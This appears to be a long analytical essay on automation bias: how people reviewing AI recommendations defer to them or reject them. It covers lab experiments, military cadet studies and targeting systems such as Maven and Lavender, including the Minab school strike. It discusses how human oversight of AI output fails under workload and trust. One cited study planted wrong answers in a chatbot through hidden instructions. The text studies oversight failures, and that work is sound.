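Early evidence came from a flight-planning tool. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to reroute a flight around bad weather. One version of the tool let pilots sketch routes and calculated the consequences. Another also searched for routes within limits the pilots set, such as maximum turbulence. The most automated version proposed a route as soon as the problem appeared.

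In one scenario, the software proposed a poor route because it did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who saw the proposal at the start were more likely to choose that route than pilots who had to sketch their own. All of them were professionals working on a familiar kind of problem, and all could have explored alternatives. The experimenters had them think aloud, and concluded that the tool's design had affected both how they explored the options and what they chose.

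Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both error types in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Eighty students did a simplified flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half had an aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. The experimenters told these students that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

When the aid failed to report an event, students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students watching the same gauges without an aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it. The first result is stronger evidence because the second has no comparison rate, since students without an aid never received a wrong instruction. The students also had little at stake, and real instruments are seldom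 known to be infallible, as these gauges were.

The experiment closest to targeting is *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007), by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman. Eighteen people did a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task, matching enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. One kind of automated support only organised the information. Three others recommended decisions by ranking all the options, showing the best few or giving a single answer. The support was right in either 60 or 80 percent of cases.

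Participants made decisions faster with correct support than by hand. When support that was 80 percent reliable gave a wrong answer, accuracy fell more with the three kinds that recommended decisions than with the kind that only organised information. When support that was 60 percent reliable was wrong, accuracy fell with both types. This fits the earlier finding that losses grow once software chooses actions. It also suggests that people using fairly reliable support had stopped working out the answer for themselves. The sample was small, with 18 participants, and included no soldiers, though researchers have since tested soldiers separately.

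### Why a reviewer is not an independent check

Human review is not a fully independent check even when the reviewer never sees the recommendation, because an image that confuses software may also confuse a person. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who judged those 100 cases without seeing the recommendations might catch only 60 of the errors, letting 40 through. If the same reviewer sees the recommendations first and defers to them, they might catch only 20 and let 80 through. The number to watch is:

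wrong recommendations accepted = wrong recommendations × share of them that the reviewer accepts

An organisation can measure that share only on cases where the system is wrong. A reviewer who approves everything would be right in 900 of the 1,000 cases and seem to perform well, but would add nothing to safety.

A decision-support system can lead people to do less of the checking that is meant to catch its mistakes. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) measured how much people checked the safety of prescriptions with and without software that raised alerts. People checked less when they had the software, and when it was wrong, less checking was associated with more errors.

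Sceptical reviewers make mistakes too, because they reject some correct recommendations. Suppose the careful reviewer wrongly rejects 10 percent of the 900 correct ones and the deferential reviewer rejects 1 percent:

| | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations rejected | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful reviewer | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Deferential reviewer | 80 | 9 | 89 |

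The careful reviewer makes the most mistakes in total, and even does worse than having no reviewer. But the two kinds of mistake rarely do equal harm. If accepting a wrong recommendation is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the two reviewers do equal harm when:

40*k* + 90 = 80*k* + 9

This gives a *k* of about 2, and the careful reviewer does better when *k* is higher. Striking the wrong building is usually more than twice as bad as passing up a valid target, but this is less clear when the target is a launcher about to fire. The right amount of scepticism therefore depends on the decision as well as on the software's accuracy.

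### When a better system helps

Lyell and Coiera found that people make more of these errors with systems that are consistently accurate. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* similarly reports that users are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do at once and when they are near the end of a shift.

People may stop checking a system because it is predictable, even if it is not particularly good. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people supervised an automated engine monitor while doing other flying tasks. They missed many more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. Whether the constant level was high or low made little difference.

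As AI improves, a system will probably make fewer errors, and its users will miss a larger share of them. Whether the number of missed errors falls depends on which changes more. Suppose a new version makes 50 errors per 1,000 recommendations instead of 100, but its good record leads the reviewer to miss 90 percent of them instead of 40 percent. The number of missed errors rises from 40 to 45.

In the unit's own records, the software would appear to make a twelfth as many mistakes, because reviewers caught 60 errors with the old version and now catch five. Nobody would have a record of the 45 errors that reviewers missed unless somebody later checked what was actually there.

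The total is certain to fall if the new system alone makes fewer errors than the old system and its reviewer let through together, which in this example is 40 per 1,000. If the new system makes between 40 and 100 errors per 1,000, whether the total falls depends on how much the checking declines.

This assumes that the number of recommendations stays the same. If the better system leads a headquarters to process 5,000 recommendations in the time it used to spend on 1,000, a system that makes only 20 errors per 1,000 still produces 100 errors, and more errors can go undetected than before.

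In medicine, decision support usually reduces the total number of errors. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews studies of decision support, with a focus on health care, and reports that most find better overall performance with it, although they often overlook the new errors it introduces. In the prescribing simulation, participants followed wrong alerts in more than half of cases, but correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors. A hospital can therefore be right to install such software even if it harms some patients.

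### Do people defer to current AI?

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. In one study they cite, when people wrote with a chatbot's help, both their text and their opinions moved towards its suggestions. Someone who drafts a report this way may sincerely agree with it on review, which makes the bias hard for them to notice.

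Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, counted nine studies that found automation bias, though they listed one of them twice, and four that did not. Five of the studies that found the bias gave crowd workers, whom researchers pay online for small tasks, jobs such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks outside their work. When experts did something close to their real job, three studies found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none.

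Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies may come from participants who had no reason to review the recommendations properly. If so, military analysts might be less prone to bias, because they know their subject and have a great deal at stake. However, Parasuraman and Manzey had concluded from older research that experts are also susceptible. The studies also differed in their tasks. Most of those that found bias asked participants to predict something from incomplete data, which is harder than judging what is already there. A military analyst may do both, such as forecasting an enemy attack and identifying a vehicle.

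Ziadeh and Knoche also point out that searching through images or text is tiring, and that tired users may look only at what the AI has highlighted. Even an analyst who is expert at recognising launchers will miss one if they never look at the part of the image that contains it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested the effect of motivation more directly. They ran three experiments at the Wharton School using seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. Some participants could choose to consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, shown next to the question. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, always with a short explanation. The researchers planted the errors, so the results do not depend on how capable GPT-4o was.

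In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed it 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because some of those participants would have made the same mistake anyway. People working alone got 54.2 percent of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by choosing the same tempting answer. The people who chose to consult the chatbot may also have differed from those who did not.

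A fairer measure compares everyone who had access to the chatbot, whether or not they used it, with the people who had none:

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The chatbot's wrong answers lowered participants' scores by about 14 percentage points, while its right answers raised them by 25. A chatbot that was wrong half the time would therefore still have raised the average score to about 51 percent. If people's behaviour stayed the same, they would do better without the chatbot only if it was wrong more than about 64 percent of the time. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which may be reasonable for puzzles but not for military strikes.

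Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to increase people's reliance on the chatbot. In the second experiment, with 485 people, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle lowered scores both with and without the chatbot. But the limit did not reliably change how well people distinguished the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. People who consulted the chatbot followed 72.3 percent of its wrong answers under the time limit and 74.6 percent without it.

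In the third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers they received from the chatbot, compared with 20.0 percent among participants without pay or feedback. Incentives and feedback evidently help, but even participants who had both accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

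The gain looks smaller when compared with what the same people could do alone. Each participant answered one puzzle without the chatbot:

| | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

When the chatbot was wrong, it lowered unmotivated people's scores by about 12 points and motivated people's by about 19. The motivated group did better in every condition but had more to lose by deferring to the chatbot. The chatbot would stop helping unmotivated people at an error rate of about 69 percent, and motivated people at about 47 percent. Skilled analysts should be in a similar position, since the better they perform without a system, the more accurate it has to be to help them.

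Participants received both the money and the feedback or neither, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. This matters because military analysts have plenty of motivation but often little feedback. The puzzles were also easier to check than most intelligence. A participant could work out the answer on paper, whereas an analyst may have no way to confirm a chatbot's reading of an intercept.

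Experiments with doctors come closer to professional work. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Rates of automation bias differ widely between tasks. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary drug treatment. The clinicians caught a far higher share of errors than the participants in the puzzle experiments, but they had trained for the task and had the electrocardiogram in front of them.

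Using AI can also make people more confident than they should be. In the first puzzle experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at an average of 77.0 percent, against 65.3 percent for those without it. The chatbot users' confidence did not fall significantly as they received more wrong answers. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgment followed the confidence an AI expressed, and stayed high after the AI was removed.

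*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports the same problem among clinicians who worked through difficult eye cases with and without conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even when it had led them to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In about a third of cases, the increase in confidence was unjustified. Commanders often decide whether to order a second look by asking analysts how sure they are. If analysts respond as these clinicians did, they may sound surer after the software has misled them than they would have without it.

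## Experiments on reliance among soldiers and cadets

Few participants in the earlier experiments on automation bias had any military training. More recent experiments have tested officer cadets and serving personnel, who mostly deferred to AI less than the civilian results would suggest. Some of these experiments cannot show whether participants followed the AI too much or too little, because that depends on how often it was right.

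### Does knowing about AI help?

The largest of these studies, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), tested civilians on a military task. It surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten real ones.

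In most of the real rounds, a supposed team member then gave its own answer, and participants could keep or change theirs. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described it either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still undergoing testing and training. They also randomized whether its answer was right.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overestimate their understanding and follow it too readily, and well-informed people to rely on it about as much as they should. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into an index from 0 to 1, and estimated how often people changed their answer after seeing the AI's input. The estimated rate was 20 percent at the bottom of the index, 25 percent in the middle and 16 percent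 at the top.

The fall is less certain than the rise. The estimates come from a formula for the log-odds of changing an answer, which is the logarithm of the chance of changing it divided by the chance of keeping it. With *x* as the index, and leaving out the other variables, the formula is:

log-odds = constant + 1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

This curve peaks at an index of about 0.42, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so most were on the rising part. The 16 percent appears to be the formula's value for an index of 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. At 0.9 the formula gives about 19 percent, which is close to the rate among people who knew nothing. The raw averages peak earlier and then decline, but they also depend on a small number of high scorers. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

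A larger problem is that the curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. Someone who accepts only correct advice and someone who accepts only wrong advice could both change 16 percent of their answers. The curve therefore doesn't measure how well people choose when to follow AI.

An appendix to the study comes closer to measuring that choice by looking at cases where people, on the AI's advice, either corrected a mistake or replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among participants who had done badly during practice, the share of these changes that were corrections rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps, at least for people who are weak at the task.

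Many participants were very weak at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has no better judgment to rely on, so following the AI doesn't lower their accuracy on average. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right. That difference seems sensible, since people who did well in practice had more reason to trust themselves.

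### Fewer wrong answers followed

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They emailed 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey in return for a small course bonus. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

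To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer. They counted how often people switched to the AI's wrong answer:

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

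The last two rows differ mainly because they use different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures are shares of all rounds, including those in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed a wrong answer. About half the advice was wrong, which leaves roughly 258 relevant rounds for cadets and 796 for civilians. Dividing the errors by those numbers gives 7.8 percent for cadets and 18.0 percent for civilians, close to the published estimates, which also adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The higher pair is the better one to compare with other studies of wrong advice.

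Even those figures include rounds in which the AI agreed with a participant's wrong first answer, though it could mislead only participants whose first answer was right. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, when cadets got 77 percent right and civilians 52 percent, the AI led cadets to abandon about 10 percent of their right answers and civilians about 35 percent. These estimates are rough because practice had no time limit and nothing hid the aircraft. They suggest that the published comparison, if anything, understates the difference between the groups.

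The cause of the difference is less clear. The civilians' practice scores were again close to chance, so they had little reason to prefer their own answers. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability.

Cadets also changed their answers less often, whether the advice came from AI or a human analyst. The rates are 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians in the paper's descriptive tables, but 6.5 and 11.6 percent in its text. It isn't clear why these differ, but in both cases cadets changed their answers about 60 percent as often as civilians did. Anyone who changes fewer answers will follow wrong advice less often, and a cadet who ignored the AI completely would have shown no automation bias. Showing that cadets judged the advice better would require comparing how often they followed it when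 it was right and when it was wrong.

Cadets changed 8.5 percent of their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 percent when it was described as still being tested. Civilians barely distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment. It was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the result also shows that a reassuring description can make future officers follow a system more without improving their decisions.

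The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching on technology and decision-making may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge that the study cannot establish this. Cadets knew more about AI, scoring 0.41 on the index against 0.25 for civilians, and were more cautious about it. Among civilians, those who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed led by 7 points. But once the researchers accounted for which group people belonged to, neither index scores nor attitudes significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

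The civilians also took the survey in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT became widely known, and the cadets took it three years later. The researchers argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on the state of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. The first point is sound, but the test also measures how people respond to advice from an AI, and by 2025 many young people had seen a chatbot give a wrong answer that sounded confident. Some of the cadets' caution may therefore be due to when they were tested rather than to their training. Testing a new group of civilians would settle the question fairly cheaply.

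### How much correct advice did cadets reject?

Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 percent for civilians. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. If that were true, officers who ignore good software would be a bigger problem for an army than officers who follow bad software.

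The counts suggest that this measure of aversion is much too high. Each participant did five easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved an AI. The expected number of easy rounds with AI advice is therefore:

236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524 for cadets

702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 for civilians

The study's totals of 516 and 1,592 are close to these, so they probably include every easy round with AI advice. If the researchers had kept only the rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, the totals should have been about half as large.

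The researchers counted someone as following the AI's advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, so the 229 cases of "aversion" would mean that they rejected it 89 percent of the time.

An invented example shows how counting agreement as rejection could produce such a figure. Suppose cadets receive correct advice in 100 rounds. In 77 of them, they already have the right answer and keep it. In the other 23 they are wrong, and they accept the AI's correction 11 times and reject it 12 times, a rejection rate of about half. If every unchanged answer counts as a rejection, however, the total is 89 rejections in 100 rounds (77 + 12).

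The true rate of aversion could be higher or lower than in this example. The researchers caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. They recorded each participant's first answer, so their data should allow a better measure. The 44 percent should not count as evidence that cadets are averse to AI until someone publishes the rate for rounds in which participants started out wrong and the AI was right.

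The experiment could not test omission errors either, because every aircraft appeared on the screen for participants to classify, and when there was no advice, they gave one answer and moved on.

### Labels that made no difference

In an experiment in August and September 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues gave 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy correct and incorrect labels on moving video (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets played the operator of a remote-controlled gun protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each of 12 clips, about 20 seconds long, a stranger appeared and the cadet decided whether to shoot. The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so each clip had a correct answer.

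The stranger held either a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and either a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had no labels, while others showed boxes and labels like those of object-recognition software. The labels were wrong in half of the labelled versions. Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the correct decision.

Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets relied on what they could see for themselves. The researchers had also told the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. Warning people that software is fallible may therefore lead them to disregard correct labels along with wrong ones.

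The cadets could have used help with the clearer clips of a person holding a camera. If the published model is a standard logit, as its format suggests, its coefficients imply that cadets made the correct decision in about 93 percent of the clearer clips with a rifle but wrongly shot the person in about 71 percent of those with a camera. If a correct label did nothing to prevent these errors, they are a better example of harmful algorithm aversion than anything in the West Point results.

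However, the published model estimates a single effect of labels for each set of clips. A correct label might have helped cadets identify the camera but made no difference with the rifle, which they already recognised. In the other set, cadets were right about 95 percent of the time at the higher resolution, so correct labels could improve their accuracy only slightly.

The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. In the clearer rifle-and-camera clips, the margin of error would allow correct labels to raise or lower a 50 percent chance of a correct decision by about ten percentage points, a difference that would matter to an army when the decision is whether to shoot someone. Finding no significant effect is good evidence that the cadets did not follow the labels blindly, but only weak evidence that the labels had no influence.

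### Is a rejected strike a sign of aversion?

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the military study with the most participants, concerned strikes rather than identification. The study, which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July, used a replica of a decision-support system that a military had used for targeting. According to its abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments. The abstract reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

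*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar at the University of Haifa, did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system. The gap was especially apparent when the expected collateral damage was high, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky does not give the size of these effects, and he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

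The University of Haifa project *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* was designed to test whether personnel would defer more to AI than to human analysts, and they deferred less. This is important evidence against the assumption, which Shereshevsky finds throughout the legal and ethical literature, that people will simply approve whatever a targeting system recommends.

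But officers who defer to AI less than to humans may still defer to it too much. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account describes a correct decision for each strike. Suppose a human analyst and an AI each propose 100 strikes, and 70 in each set are justified. If officers approve 90 of the analyst's strikes and 80 of the AI's, they seem averse to AI, yet they have approved at least 10 unjustified strikes from the AI and at least 20 from the analyst.

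Treating the two sources differently may also be reasonable. An officer can ask a human analyst where the information came from and whether anything about it seemed odd, and can hold the analyst responsible for the answer. If officers believe that the AI makes more mistakes than the analyst, they should approve fewer of its strikes, particularly when a mistake would kill many civilians. The result would show aversion only if the AI was at least as reliable as the analyst and the participants had good reason to know it. But preferring human sources can be a mistake, as it was on the *Vincennes*.

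The effect of the added detail is similarly hard to interpret. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three pieces of source data to each proposed strike. If so, the finding depends partly on comparing two separate experiments, whose participants may have differed in other ways. The gap could also have closed either because the added detail made people more willing to approve strikes proposed by the AI or because it made them more careful about approving those proposed by analysts.

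According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations". But explanations may make bad recommendations more convincing as well as good ones. To show that the evaluations were also more accurate, the researchers would have to test whether participants rejected recommendations that the source data contradicted.

Another commenter asked how aversion could be so strong when reports from Gaza described officers approving targets in as little as 20 seconds. The findings and the reports are compatible, because someone who distrusts a system in a survey may still approve its output when many more targets are waiting. Participants may also have answered more cautiously because they knew researchers were watching.

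Surveys of military attitudes to AI have a similar limitation. Kahn and colleagues cite Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025), a conjoint experiment in the US military, in which people judge descriptions whose features vary at random so that researchers can work out how much each feature matters. Kahn and colleagues read this study and an earlier one of cadets as showing that some military groups trust AI in principle but take a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and oversee it. This fits the caution in the other studies. But these surveys measure what people say they would accept, and someone who sincerely favours strict oversight can still miss an error such as a mislabelled lorry.

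### Conditions the experiments did not reproduce

The four experiments in which people made decisions with a source of advice compare as follows:

| Participants | Task | Stakes | Time limit | Known correct answer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 adults in nine countries | Identify aircraft | Hypothetical | 7 or 10 seconds | Yes, but the main measure ignores it | People with middling knowledge of AI changed answers most |
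| 236 West Point cadets and 702 young civilians | Identify aircraft | Hypothetical | 7 or 10 seconds | Yes | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often |
| 81 Australian officer cadets | Shoot or hold fire | Simulated shooting | About 20 seconds | Yes | Labels had no significant effect |
| 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | Hypothetical, with varying civilian harm | None described | None described | More approvals for human sources, and a smaller or no gap with more detail |

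The experiments with a known correct answer also used unusually inaccurate AI, which an army would not knowingly field. In the aircraft task, the AI's advice was right about half the time, no better than chance, and half of the Australian labels were wrong. The best policy was to ignore the AI whenever participants could see the answer themselves, so these tests favored participants who distrusted it. None of them had the long run of correct output that leads operators to stop checking, so the same cadets might do worse with software that was right 98% of the time.

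The tests were also short. West Point cadets made ten decisions in a median of 12 minutes, and the Australians made 12 decisions. No participants were late in a long night shift with a backlog of recommendations, or had to choose between checking one target properly and moving on to the next. Experiments of this length can show how people treat an unfamiliar adviser, but complacency may take weeks to develop.

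These participants also had no commander asking why the list was taking so long, and they could reject the AI's recommendations without risk to their careers or to soldiers waiting for support. In a headquarters, an analyst who keeps rejecting recommendations has to explain each delay, but can justify approvals by citing the software's record. That pressure could lead even a sceptical analyst to approve recommendations they doubt, and a survey experiment on individuals would not detect it.

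## AI recommendations in recent military operations

Real operations have the backlogs, deadlines and impatient commanders that the experiments lacked. They are also harder to learn from, because nobody can repeat a strike to see what the same people would have decided without the software. Most public information about AI in recent operations comes from journalists and their unnamed sources, who tend to know more about what happened than about what each operator was thinking.

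### Maven and the pace of targeting

The usual evidence that the Maven Smart System saves labour comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 during the Iraq war. The smaller group was working in trials rather than a war, and equal output doesn't mean it chose the right targets as often.

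It is also unclear which work disappeared. If software replaced many people who copied coordinates between databases, this could happen without making anyone's judgments harder. But suppose 200 of the 2,000 people used to check targets, and all 20 people in the new cell do so now. Each person would have ten times as many targets to check and, by the utilisation formula, would be busier than before unless each check took at most a tenth of the time.

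In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure long-term funding. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, says that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software proposed the target or only that a planner viewed the target on Maven's map, so the figure does not show how many strikes began with a recommendation. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the war, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) says that Maven was running Anthropic's model Claude and helped to prioritise targets as well as generate them.

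In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an AI Acceleration Strategy to remove barriers to the technology. A memo quoted by Hindustan Times promised to put leading American models "directly in the hands of our three million civilian and military personnel". According to The Indian Express, some intelligence officials told CNN that rapid adoption was pressing analysts to produce and share information faster. A policy of adopting AI quickly can therefore push people to work faster, although no public evidence links the strategy to a particular mistake.

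*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm rose after the AI was introduced, but this does not show that AI caused the rise, since the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could have changed at the same time.

### Lavender and an error rate that commanders accepted

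The Israeli system Lavender scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Yuval Abraham described it in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said that it had marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong about roughly one in ten, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, notes that the investigation described personnel often acting as a "rubber stamp".

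One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Confirming that the target was a man would catch cases where the software had marked a woman, but not cases where it had marked the wrong man.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its information systems were tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly true, because officers under pressure may skip an examination that the rules require. In December 2024, The Washington Post's *Israel built an ‘AI factory’ for war* reported a debate among senior Israeli officers about whether intelligence from AI was getting enough scrutiny. The debate supports the general concern about checking, but it does not confirm the figures of 20 seconds or 10 percent.

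Abraham's account suggests that officers approved targets in 20 seconds because their commanders had accepted Lavender's error rate, rather than because of automation bias. His sources said that the army had checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand, found about 90 percent of them correct and then authorised wide use of the system. If so, commanders knew roughly how often it would be wrong. An officer who followed their orders may also have had an accurate idea of the error rate, or may even have distrusted the system, as many of the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* apparently did. In that case, teaching officers to be more sceptical would achieve little while they had only 20 seconds per name.

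But the commanders could themselves have misjudged the system. In a hypothetical case, the system correctly marks 95 percent of the 1,000 people with the highest scores and 85 percent of the next 1,000, so a sample of both groups shows 90 percent accuracy. Commanders then want more targets, so they lower the cut-off score and add another 1,000 people, of whom only 70 percent are correctly marked. Accuracy across the whole list falls to about 83 percent, but everyone may still quote the earlier figure of 90 percent.

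### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern city of Minab, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*. NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible (WBOI, *New report details airstrike on Iranian school*, 2026).

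Published death tolls for the Minab school strike differ. In March, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the toll at 175 or more, and Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* says that 168 of the dead were schoolgirls. The best-supported total is 156, from the final count that Minab's prosecutor gave in early April, which is reproduced in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). This count is also the most detailed: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. Of the pupils, 73 were boys and 47 were girls, which cannot be reconciled with 168 schoolgirls. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted more than 150 dead, including about 120 children, and Bloomberg counted 123 children.

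Bloomberg reconstructed the causes in September from interviews with people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. For years, satellite images had shown new walls, separate entrances and a football pitch. A US analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and filed a note, but in a system not connected to the main database. Targeting staff later used that database, which still listed the site as a Guards facility.

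The wrong label then went into Maven along with other possible targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. This does not establish that the software found or chose the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March, based on interviews with former military leaders, that the compound would have been a "deliberate target", which people select in advance from intelligence and satellite images. They said the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The two accounts are compatible, since people could have listed the site before Maven ranked it. Neither explains who or what moved the site into the first day's strikes.

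According to Berliner Zeitung, some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, relied on Maven to flag outdated or contradictory data. Bloomberg could not find out why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for detecting flaws in it, and there is no evidence its software malfunctioned, according to the company. If both accounts are right, these staff wrongly thought Maven performed this check, and would then have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was current. This is the clearest human-factors problem in the case, although nobody has said how many people made the assumption or whether any of them reviewed the school.

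Workload probably also contributed. Negotiations with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, and staff had days for work that would once have been allotted weeks or months. They reassessed and approved more than 1,000 targets in that time. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, but a person still needs time to compare a label with a photograph. Working around the clock for five days, the staff would have had to approve a target about every seven minutes. The actual number of days and reviewers is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate each reviewer's workload.

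About three dozen people, including imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, took part between the first analysis and the launch. They documented each step, and the responsible commander confirmed that the intelligence was sufficient. Yet the investigators found that people throughout the chain were highly confident in the wrong classification.

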